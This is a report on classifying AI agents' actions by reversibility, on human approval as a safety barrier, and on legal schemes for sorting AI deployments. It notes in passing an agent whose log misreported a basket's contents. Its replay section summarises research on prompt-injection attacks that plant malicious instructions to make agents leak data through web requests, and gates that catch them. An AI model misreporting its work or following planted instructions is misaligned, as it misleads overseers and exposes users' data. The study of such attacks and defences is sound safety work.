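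The company could change the grade by holding each payment until the next morning and letting staff cancel it with one click. A small refund would then be easy to undo. It would fail only one condition, exposure to dishonest customers, so it would qualify for bounded autonomy. Under the twelve classes, it would arguably move from class 9 to class 8.

### What it takes to undo an action

All of these schemes depend on somebody judging correctly whether an action is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint from November 2026, examine that judgement in detail. They set three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were:

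1. Somebody has recorded the earlier state in full.
2. The agent, or whoever it acts for, already has the authority to put that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A log of every change may meet the first condition and neither of the others. If the conditions fail, *compensation* may still be possible, which means taking a further action that leads to an acceptable result at a limited and known cost. A shop that charges a customer twice can return the second payment, but the customer may have gone without the money for a week. The distinction separates two of the five classes:

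| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
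| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act alone |

For the refund agent, reading an account is R0. Saving a draft is R1 if the system keeps the previous version and no outsider sees the new one. A payment is R2 if the company can take the money back by itself at a known cost, but R3 if it needs the recipient's bank to cooperate. The classes don't measure severity, so a $200,000 payment can be in the same class as a $20 one. Waghmare and Sufi intend the classes to be used alongside limits on severity and permissions.

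The software assigns each action a class based on the tool and the details of the request. If an action has several effects, the most serious one decides the class. Any action that uses an unknown tool gets R4. A company can lower the class of an edit to a private file by saving a copy first, but the software applies the stricter class unless it gets confirmation that the copy exists. The classes are based on what the agent asks the tool to do, so they don't cover a tool that malfunctions.

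### When undoing causes more damage

Restoring an earlier state can erase work done since then. Suppose a customer has a $100 balance with a shop, and an agent wrongly adds $200. The customer then spends $50, which leaves $250. If the shop restores the old $100 balance, it erases the purchase as well as the mistake. It should instead subtract $200 from the current balance, which leaves the correct $50.

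Waghmare and Sufi tested ways to undo an agent's edit to a text file after someone else had edited the same file. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased the later edit every time. A *three-way merge* instead compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version. It removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged for a person to sort out when both had changed the same line.

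Similar problems occurred in other software. In one database test, an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table undid the agent's action but also erased the other person's row. Because the database then looked exactly as it had at the start, a test that compared only the beginning and the end would have counted this as a perfect recovery. In Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code, a command meant to undo the agent's latest change instead removed a colleague's newer change from the branch and left the agent's in place.

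Recovery can also depend on details that the tool's name does not reveal, so "close tab", for example, has no single correct class. When the researchers closed a tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, reopening the tab restored the text in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox but not Safari. None of the three restored unsaved text from a more elaborate editor.

Disclosure is different because a backup can't restore the company's control over who knows something. If the agent emails one customer's account details to another, the company can delete its copy of the message, but the recipient may already have read it or passed it on. Waghmare and Sufi therefore rate any intended delivery of content to outsiders as R4, and don't allow a company to lower that class while the action still discloses something. Their rules are less clear about incidental notices, such as an automatic email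 about a change to a record. At present these don't raise the class, although the company can't take them back either.

### How well the classes work

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. They rated 333 of the tools R0 and 115 R4. These ratings are drafts, and they cover the tools available to agents, so they don't show how often deployed agents take irreversible actions.

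The protocol already lets tool makers label a tool as read-only, destructive or open to the outside world. The researchers converted these labels into classes for the 481 tools they could compare, and 118 of the results differed from their own ratings. The labels gave a stricter class for 85 tools and a looser one for 33. No combination of labels produces R2, because the protocol has no way to express compensation.

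The labels and the draft ratings differed on whether the agent would need approval to use 61 tools. For 41 of them, only the labels required approval, and for the other 20, only the draft ratings did. Ten of those 20 had a draft rating of R4, although their labels implied that they had no effect. Either the labels or the ratings could be wrong in such cases, so the comparison shows how much they differ but not which is more accurate.

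The only human review gives reason for caution about the ratings. Sufi, one of the authors, reviewed 150 tools, rated 148 and left two undecided for lack of evidence. Only 75 matched the draft ratings, while 67 were stricter and six looser. For 139 of them, Sufi approved, in batches, ratings that an AI system had proposed. The review was therefore not independent, and Waghmare and Sufi don't present the match rate as a measure of accuracy.

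The disagreements were mostly in the middle of the scale. The review matched 28 of 34 draft ratings of R0 and 30 of 34 ratings of R4, but only one of 31 ratings of R1. It moved the other 30 to classes in which an agent has to ask or may not act alone. The disagreements over R1 matter because it is the class that lets an agent change something before anyone knows about it. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, so the match rate across all 536 tools could be higher than in the review.

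The researchers also checked 738 combinations of rules and requests, and the software gave the expected class every time. But they derived the expected classes from the same rules, so the check shows that the software follows its rules, but not whether those rules are right.

### Replaying recorded attacks

To see how the classes would work in practice, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of agents built on one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of these, 949 had malicious instructions planted in material the agent might read, and the other 1,209 were benign. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of those the researchers could link the success to a particular action.

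They compared two ways of deciding when to ask for approval. A simple rule required approval for actions that write something but not for reading. A session-aware gate kept track of what the agent had read. Once the agent had read any data, the gate treated every action that could send data out as R4, unless the destination was on an approved list. Fetching a web page can send data out because the address the agent requests can contain private information.

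| | Read/write rule | Session-aware gate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack actions stopped for approval | 18 of 29 | 29 of 29 |
| Approval points in 1,209 benign runs | 1,895 | 1,904 |

The gate caught 11 more attack actions than the comparison but required nine more approval points. All 11 came from one simulated workplace chat system, and the gate caught them only because it treated web requests as possible leaks. When the researchers treated web requests as ordinary reading, the gate caught 18 attack actions, the same number as the comparison. The result is good evidence for monitoring the web requests agents make after reading private data, but weak evidence that the gate would stop other kinds of attack.

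Even with a perfect score on 29 cases, the gate could still miss about 10% of attack actions if the cases were independent and typical of real attacks. They are neither independent nor typical, since the researchers left out 18 successful attacks that they could not link to an action. The replay also could not show what would have happened after a pause. A person might have approved the harmful action, or the agent might have tried something else after a refusal.

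The gate did not reduce the number of approvals in benign runs, although Waghmare and Sufi had expected it to. Saving copies of private files so that more edits would count as restorable removed only one approval point. Of the 770 benign runs in which the agent originally completed its task, 651 would have stopped at least once to wait for a person.

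## How much safety does human approval add?

Several of the schemes for grading agents' actions respond to a risky action by making the agent ask a person first. The value of this depends on how often the person would stop a bad action. Engineers at refineries and chemical plants treat such a person as a *barrier*, with a probability of failing when needed, just as they would treat a valve. (The controllability grade for cars depends on a similar estimate.)

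### The credit for an operator

When the pressure in a boiler rises, an alarm sounds and an operator has to shut off the fuel. HSE assumes that in a well-designed system, an operator typically fails to take the correct action in 10% of cases, and so reduces the risk by a factor of ten. If the plant takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps reviewing them, the failure rate may be as low as 1%, but no lower.

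A plant that claims more than this factor of ten has to meet a stricter standard. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance for inspectors, then treats the sensor, alarm, operator and valve together as a safety instrumented system, the same category as an automatic cut-off. Even a claim of ten has to be justified. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* presents a tool for judging whether a plant can make that claim, based partly on how soon a response is needed and how long the operator needs to decide and act.

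The boiler in the earlier example needed an automatic cut-off that failed no more than once in 2,000 demands, which is SIL 3. If an operator corrects nine out of ten pressure rises before the cut-off is needed, the cut-off has to act only a tenth as often. One failure in 200 demands is then acceptable, and SIL 2 is enough.

This calculation assumes that the operator and the cut-off fail independently. Suppose instead that the alarm and the cut-off share a pressure sensor, and that a faulty sensor causes 40% of the cut-off's failures. When the sensor fails, the alarm stays silent and the cut-off doesn't act. The two barriers then fail together about once in 435 demands, more than four times as often as the owner can accept. The Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), part of HSE, warns that it is hard to show independence for operators, who both run the process and respond when it goes wrong.

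Approving an AI system's actions is harder than responding to an alarm, because an alarm signals that something is probably wrong, while an approval request can look much the same whether the action is right or wrong. It is therefore optimistic to assume that an approver fails only 10% of the time.

### What an approver needs

HSE's guidance sets conditions for relying on an operator, some of them from an industry guide called EEMUA 191. They carry over fairly well to a clerk who approves an agent's refunds. The table adds authority to refuse, which policies on human oversight often require:

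| Condition | Operator in a control room | Clerk approving refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | Can assess the alarm and act before harm occurs | Can read the request before the payment has to go out |
| Independent information | The alarm is separate from the control system | Sees the original order, not just the agent's summary |
| Competence | Has training and a simple written procedure | Knows the refund policy well enough to spot a mistake |
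| Authority to refuse | May shut down the process | Can reject a refund without a penalty for slow work |
| Manageable number of cases | Never gets more alarms than one person can handle | Has few enough requests to read each one properly |

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of what happens without independent information. In a study of people using a web-browsing agent, one person ordered a pizza with two side dishes, read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the basket, and believed it, although the basket held only two.

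Approval requests can also omit information the user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found 31 in which the request was uninformative. A request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but a user who approves it allows every command in the script. In 80 of the reports, users had switched to automatic approval, which the study attributes to the burden of answering hundreds of requests in a session.

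People who use an agent also have a conflicting interest. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that they have to supervise the agent while pursuing their own goals. Each time they refuse an action, they delay the work they wanted done.

### What a falling detection rate costs

An approver who catches a share $d$ of an agent's mistakes lets through the remaining $1-d$. For 10,000 refunds and an error rate of 1%, the agent makes 100 mistakes:

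| Detection rate | Mistakes that go through | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 100 times |
| 90% | 10 | 10 times |
| 80% | 20 | 5 times |
| 50% | 50 | 2 times |
| 20% | 80 | 1.25 times |

A small drop in the detection rate matters most when the approver catches nearly all errors. A drop from 99% to 90% multiplies the missed errors by ten, while a drop from 50% to 41% increases them by less than a fifth. The detection rate also affects whether the check is worth its cost. If the $2 check on a $20 refund catches only 20% of errors instead of 80%, it pays for itself only when the agent is wrong more than half the time.

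A reviewer's catch rate may also fall as the number of requests grows. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. For example, a reviewer might have a capacity of 25 requests while an agent proposes 100 actions, with ten dangerous ones spread evenly among them. If the reviewer sees all 100, about 4.4 dangerous actions go through. If software instead selects 30 actions for review, including only eight of the dangerous ones, the reviewer catches nearly all eight. About 2.1 dangerous actions then go through in total, including the two the software missed.

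Turan ran the model on 125 deliberately difficult actions by coding agents. With a reviewer capacity of 25, reviewing every action let through 57% of the dangerous ones. The best policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let through 42% of the dangerous ones. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve, and the result follows from it, so these figures don't show how real reviewers behave. The model also gives the reviewer no breaks to recover. But it shows that asking for more approvals isn't automatically safer.

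It can also be unclear what a reviewer should catch. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the "cautious" one only 45.

### Experiments with wrong advice

People tend to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it, which psychologists call *automation bias*. A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias in mammography. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

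| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists failed to stop wrong suggestions between 55% and 80% of the time, compared with HSE's figure of 10% for an operator. The radiologists' figures compare results after right and wrong advice, without a baseline of no advice, so part of the difference between the two may come from right suggestions helping. The suggestions were also simulated, and a hospital would probably notice if a real product were wrong in 30% of cases.

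*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, with and without AI advice. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, too few to show whether experience removes the bias or, as in the mammography experiment, only reduces it.

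Warning people that an AI system is unreliable may not stop them from following its wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians did so even after this warning.

Radiologists at least form their own view of an image, whereas people who supervise an agent often see only finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and six programming tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning it passed the visible checks but broke one of the task's requirements. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

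Participants fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a result. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent almost twice as long on tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes versus 5.8), though they probably spent some of that time fixing it.

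Visible failures seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The tasks varied greatly in difficulty, with the share of silent defects fixed ranging from 8% to 75% by task. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for difficulty, but the sample is small and a larger study needs to confirm the result.

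A better display may not make human approval much more reliable. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with 12 people. The participants found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people who had used the old display.

### A car with one barrier left

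In March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's investigation, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows how the car's operator became the only protection left. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It kept switching her classification among vehicle, bicycle and other, and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it couldn't predict her path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact.

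Uber had programmed the car to delay emergency braking for one second, in case of a false alarm and to let the operator take over. After that, the car would brake as hard as the system allowed only if this could still prevent the crash, not if it could only make the crash less severe. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes couldn't prioritise conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

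The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The last barrier was therefore missing about three times as often on that trip as HSE's 10% figure would imply, even without counting slow reactions. She looked up about a second before the impact. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

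But Uber had given her a job that people do badly. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB notes that people become worse at detecting a machine's failures as those failures become rarer. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Uber filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the footage. Even so, it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules in the 11 months to February 2018, so it had evidence that operators were an unreliable safeguard.

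After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and installed cameras that sound an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and limited its tests to 25 miles an hour. The first two changes strengthen human oversight, and the others reduce how much safety depends on it. In Uber's simulation of the crash, its newer software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and prevented the collision.

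### Do oversight rules make things worse?

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. The agency doesn't assign legal blame, but this ranking illustrates a broader concern that human oversight makes the person with the least control over a system's design responsible for its failures.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) surveys 41 policy documents on public agencies' use of algorithms, most of them passed or proposed laws. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some call for "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times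 as often as they were. American judges do overrule risk scores, but often to detain people whom the algorithm recommended releasing.

Green also argues that an ineffective rule can do harm. If lawmakers believe a person will catch an algorithm's errors, they may permit an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, provided they kept their discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld the sentence under appeal because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it may only support decisions the judge would have reached anyway, and that a score that changes decisions needs a better safeguard than the judge's discretion.

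Green doesn't want algorithms to decide alone. He proposes that an agency first justify in writing why it needs an algorithm, with evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and then obtain public review and approval. An agency that can't trust an algorithm without frequent corrections should improve it or stop using it.

Green cites some contrary evidence, a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. His argument also applies most strongly when people judge every recommendation as it arrives, but an organisation can use people's attention in other ways.

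### Fewer and better checks

One alternative is to ask for approval only when the risk is high. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI did this for its Operator agent. The agent asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

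Reviewing only the larger refunds gives the refund company's clerk much more time for each one. One clerk approving all 10,000 refunds a month would handle about 500 per working day, with less than a minute for each. If the clerk sees only the 4% above $200, there are 20 a day and up to 24 minutes for each. The company can sort refunds reliably because the amount is easy to check. Sorting a general-purpose agent's actions is harder. The gate that Waghmare and Sufi tested would still have interrupted most harmless runs, and Turan's software could avoid missing dangerous actions only by also sending nearly all the safe ones for review.

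*Sampling* suits the small refunds. Suppose a fault makes 5% of them wrong and the clerk reviews 60 at random each day. Even a clerk who notices only 40% of wrong refunds, roughly the rate in the programming study, has about a 70% chance of catching at least one on the first day. A clerk who notices 90% has a 94% chance. Sampling can work with a mediocre reviewer because a recurring fault gives them many chances to notice it. It doesn't stop the individual mistakes, so it suits only errors the company can afford or reverse, and it is little use against a single disastrous payment.

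People can also supervise by interrupting the system when something looks wrong. If software pauses all payments when refunds in an hour exceed twice the usual number, the person who investigates already has a reason to be suspicious, much like the operator with an alarm. People also need time to act. Uber's operator had a few seconds, but a company that holds payments until the next morning gives its staff hours.

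These methods still need the evidence that Green asks for, and there have been few trials with real approvers. A company can at least test its own approvers by mixing refunds it knows are wrong in with the real ones, without telling the clerk which they are, and counting how many the clerk rejects. If a clerk catches 30 out of 30, the rule of three puts the clerk's failure rate below about 10%, provided the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones and the clerk is no more alert than usual during the test.

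## How do laws and official guidance sort AI deployments?

Grading agents' actions is voluntary for companies, but some classifications have legal force. Governments sort AI systems in two main ways. They can list the uses they consider risky, or describe risky effects and leave each organisation to judge whether its system could have them. The European Union relies mostly on a list and Canada mostly on effects, while the US government combines the two for its own agencies.

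### The European Union's list

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and applies most of its requirements to *high-risk* systems. Article 6 sets out two ways a system can be high-risk. The first applies to AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I, if those laws require an outside body to assess the product.

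The other route is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The entries are fairly specific. For example, the essential services section includes judging whether people are creditworthy but excludes detecting financial fraud. A system's class depends on its *intended purpose*, meaning the use its provider specifies in the instructions and marketing.

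Article 6(3) exempts some systems whose use is on the list. The system must perform one of four kinds of task, which the Act's preamble illustrates:

| Exempt task | Example |
|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting incoming documents into categories |
| Improving work that a person has already finished | Polishing the wording of a drafted document |
| Finding patterns or deviations in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Checking whether a teacher's grades depart from that teacher's usual pattern |
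| Preparing for an assessment | Translating the documents an official will read |

The exemption covers systems that pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. A system that profiles people never qualifies. *Profiling* means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their health, finances, reliability or behaviour. This rules out a large share of the systems that might otherwise qualify, because software that helps to decide about a person usually evaluates that person.

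A provider that claims an exemption must write down its reasons before it sells the system, but it doesn't need anyone's permission. A national authority can later reclassify the system, and can fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks throughout its life, check the quality of the training data, prepare technical documentation, and build in logging and a way for people to oversee the system. The system must also be suitably accurate, robust and secure. The organisation that uses it has to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to supervise it and monitor how it performs. Public bodies that use such a system usually also have to assess its effects on fundamental rights.

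The EU AI Act has a single high-risk class, whereas there are four integrity levels for industrial equipment. The provider of a tool that scores school exams has the same list of duties as the provider of one that helps control a city's gas supply, although a provider should do more under each heading when the risks are greater. The class also stays the same if the owner lets the system act by itself. For example, software used to stop people's benefits is high-risk whether it only recommends the decision or carries it out automatically.

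These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for products. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had entered into force and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The Commission missed that deadline, so for much of 2026 providers had to plan without knowing how it would interpret terms such as "preparatory task".

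### Canada's four levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that federal departments use to make administrative decisions, or to help officials make them. It sorts them by the effect of the decision on people's rights, health and economic interests, and on the environment. The definition of each level includes how easily anyone could reverse the effect and how long it would last:

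| Level | Effect of the decision | Who may make it | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, usually reversible and brief | The system alone | No special approval |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | The system alone | No special approval |
| III | High, difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person must make the final decision | The head of the department |
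| IV | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A person must make the final decision | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Departments must also get outside experts to review any system at level II or above.

Reversibility has less influence in practice than these definitions suggest. A department determines the level by answering more than 100 questions, only a few of which concern reversibility or duration. Others cover the data, the algorithm's complexity and whether the system replaces a human decision or only assists with one. The points add up to a percentage, and each level covers a quarter of the scale, so a system with an irreversible effect can be rated level II if the other answers score low enough. The scoring rubric by Irons and colleagues had the same weakness.

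The questionnaire also lets a department deduct 15% from its risk score if it earns at least 80% of the available points for precautions in areas such as consultation, data quality and privacy. Suppose a system that refuses disability payments scores 54%, which is level III. The deduction lowers its score to about 46%, which is level II, and the department no longer needs a person to make the final decision. Good consultation may well prevent some wrong refusals, but it doesn't make the remaining ones easier to reverse. It would be safer to let precautions reduce paperwork and leave the human decision in place.

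### High-impact AI in US agencies

The US Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 defines a federal agency's use of AI as *high-impact* if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. These include effects on civil liberties, access to government services, health, critical infrastructure and strategic assets.

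The memorandum adds a list of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as running safety-critical functions of dams and electrical grids, or deciding requests for federal benefits. An agency can rebut the presumption but must explain in writing why the use does not meet the definition. A use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it.

For high-impact uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. They must also give people affected by a decision a way to appeal, and ask users and the public for feedback. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work.

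The phrase "principal basis" describes the software's role, much as the military control categories do, but it sorts systems into only two classes. An output that counts for 30% of a decision may often change the result without being its principal basis. An agency could therefore use such an output to refuse thousands of people and reasonably disagree with its critics about which class the system belongs in.

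### One benefit tool under three schemes

Suppose a national agency has 1,000 emergency rent grants and 5,000 eligible applicants. An AI tool uses each applicant's income, debts, health and rental history to predict how likely they are to lose their home, and ranks the applicants by that risk. An official works down the list, checks each file and awards the grants until the money runs out.

In the EU, the tool would almost certainly be high-risk. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits or to grant them. The exemption for systems that only prepare for an official's assessment wouldn't apply, because the tool uses people's debts and health to predict whether they will lose their home, which is profiling. Its ranking also does more than prepare for the assessment, since the order largely determines who gets the money. A tool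 that only found duplicate applications would probably be exempt.

In Canada, the level would depend on what happens to the people who miss out. If they can apply again next month and are unlikely to lose their homes before then, the effect is moderate and short-term, which suggests level II. If many would be evicted, the effect is high and hard to reverse, which suggests level III. The questionnaire could raise or lower the level.

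In the United States, the tool would be presumed high-impact because it helps decide requests for a benefit. The agency would find that presumption hard to rebut, since the official follows the tool's order. The memorandum would not apply if a state government ran the programme with its own tool.

| | EU | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides the class | A listed use, and whether an exemption applies | Effects on people, including reversibility and duration | The output's role in the decision and its effect on rights or safety |
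| Likely class of the rent tool | High-risk | Level II or III | High-impact |
| Effect of having an official decide | None, because the tool profiles people | A slightly lower score | None while the ranking is the principal basis |
| Who classifies the tool first | The provider | The department | The agency |

All three schemes treat the tool as important, but only Canada's would distinguish a rent grant from a benefit with milder consequences once both are covered. The EU's classification is harder to lower, because the provider can't avoid it by promising that an official will make the final decision.

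The official's role also protects applicants less than it seems to, because the official checks the top 1,000 files and never opens the other 4,000. If the tool has wrongly placed 2% of those 4,000 too low, 80 families miss a grant without anyone having looked at their case. A department could meet Canada's requirement for a human decision at level III and still have this problem. Reviewing a random sample of the low-ranked files would find more of these errors than checking the top files a second time.

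### Medical software

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a matrix for medical software in 2014. It combines how serious the patient's condition is with what the software's output is for:

| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
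| Not serious | II | I | I |

Category IV has the greatest impact. Software "drives" management if it guides the next step, for instance by identifying patients who need another test. It "informs" management if it only offers options or gathers information. As in the car industry's table, lowering either factor by one step lowers the category by one, until it reaches the lowest category.

Software that diagnoses a stroke from a brain scan would be in category IV, but if it only flagged suspicious scans for a specialist, it would probably be in category III. The matrix imposes no duties, but the forum's later guidance recommends stronger clinical evidence and independent review of it for the higher categories.

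The boundary between the columns depends on how doctors respond to the software. In the mammography experiment described earlier, inexperienced radiologists usually gave a wrong rating when the software's suggestion was wrong. A manufacturer could describe such suggestions as information, but those radiologists came close to treating them as the diagnosis.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took part in developing the matrix, but its legal classes are different. It puts medical devices in class I, II or III according to their intended use and risk. Most class I devices need only general measures, such as registration and quality controls. The maker of a class II device usually has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A class III device normally needs full approval, based on evidence that it is safe and effective.

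Under US law, certain software that supports a health professional's decision is not a medical device, provided it doesn't analyse medical images or signals and the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on this exclusion. It no longer intends to enforce device rules merely because software gives a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

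The two approaches can treat the same program very differently. A program that matches a cancer patient's record to published treatment guidelines would be in at least category II of the matrix if the patient's condition were critical. In the United States it might need no FDA review, because the doctor can check the guideline. That makes sense if doctors do check, but the law requires only that they be able to, which is easier for a manufacturer to show than that they actually check.

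### Choosing what an agent may do

The schemes described so far all classify a system by its purpose or its effect on a decision. Guidance on agents must also cover systems that carry out the decision. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. It advises organisations to start by deciding which uses are suitable for agents and to limit an agent's powers before deploying it.

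The framework separates factors that affect how bad an error could be from factors that affect how likely one is. The possible harm depends on the field, the agent's access to sensitive data and outside systems, whether it can only read or also write, and whether its actions are reversible. The likelihood depends on factors such as the agent's autonomy and the complexity of its task. These factors are similar to the variables Ghanem, Safin and Balta use, but the framework does not combine them into a score or a fixed set of classes.

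An organisation then restricts the agent to the tools and data it needs, has it follow set procedures where the process is predictable, and makes sure it can be taken offline. The organisation requires human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment, and for unusual behaviour. Users can also set their own limits, such as a maximum purchase amount.

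The order of these steps makes sense, because an agent with tight limits needs a person's approval far less often than one with broad access. But the framework includes no threshold for acceptable risk, so two companies could follow it carefully and reach opposite conclusions about whether an agent should send payments.

### The Financial Stability Board's practices

Financial regulators have gone into more detail about payments. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published draft guidance in June 2026 and a final report on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes the guidance's 12 practices as voluntary and adaptable to an institution's size, complexity and exposure to risk. The law firm Skadden, which analyzed the draft in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026),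 still expects the practices to influence how supervisors treat banks.

The draft, the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), calls for human oversight suited to five factors, rather than sorting systems into numbered classes. The factors are how important the use is to the institution (its *materiality*), its risk, and the system's autonomy, complexity and explainability. A firm picks one or more forms of oversight. A person might approve every decision, for example on health insurance claims, where accuracy matters more than speed. For a chatbot, a person might step in only when a customer becomes frustrated. Other forms include a switch that stops the system, such as for algorithmic trading, and a right for customers to appeal, such as when an AI system refuses them a loan.

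The draft also recommends several restrictions for agents:

- The firm should define which actions it prohibits and which need approval, in particular high-risk actions and steps outside the scope that people originally gave the agent.
- It may require one or two people to approve transactions above a set value.
- It may keep agents away from payment systems, so that a person has to execute each payment.
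- It should limit an agent's contact with data, software and other agents until it is confident that the agent can use them safely.

These measures restrict what the agent can do as much as they oversee it. Keeping the agent out of the payment system is the strongest, because a mistaken payment then can't go out unless a person sends it. But it also gives up much of the benefit of using an agent for payments.

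The final report tightened the approach to approval. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, a Reuters report, lists several changes:

| Subject | June draft | Change in October |
|---|---|---|
| When an agent needs approval | At appropriate checkpoints, for high-risk actions or steps outside its scope | Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers |
| Higher-risk uses | Oversight suited to the five factors | More intensive human oversight will be critical |
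| How to think about agents | Treat them as "synthetic employees" | Recognise that they don't reason like people and may interpret goals unexpectedly |

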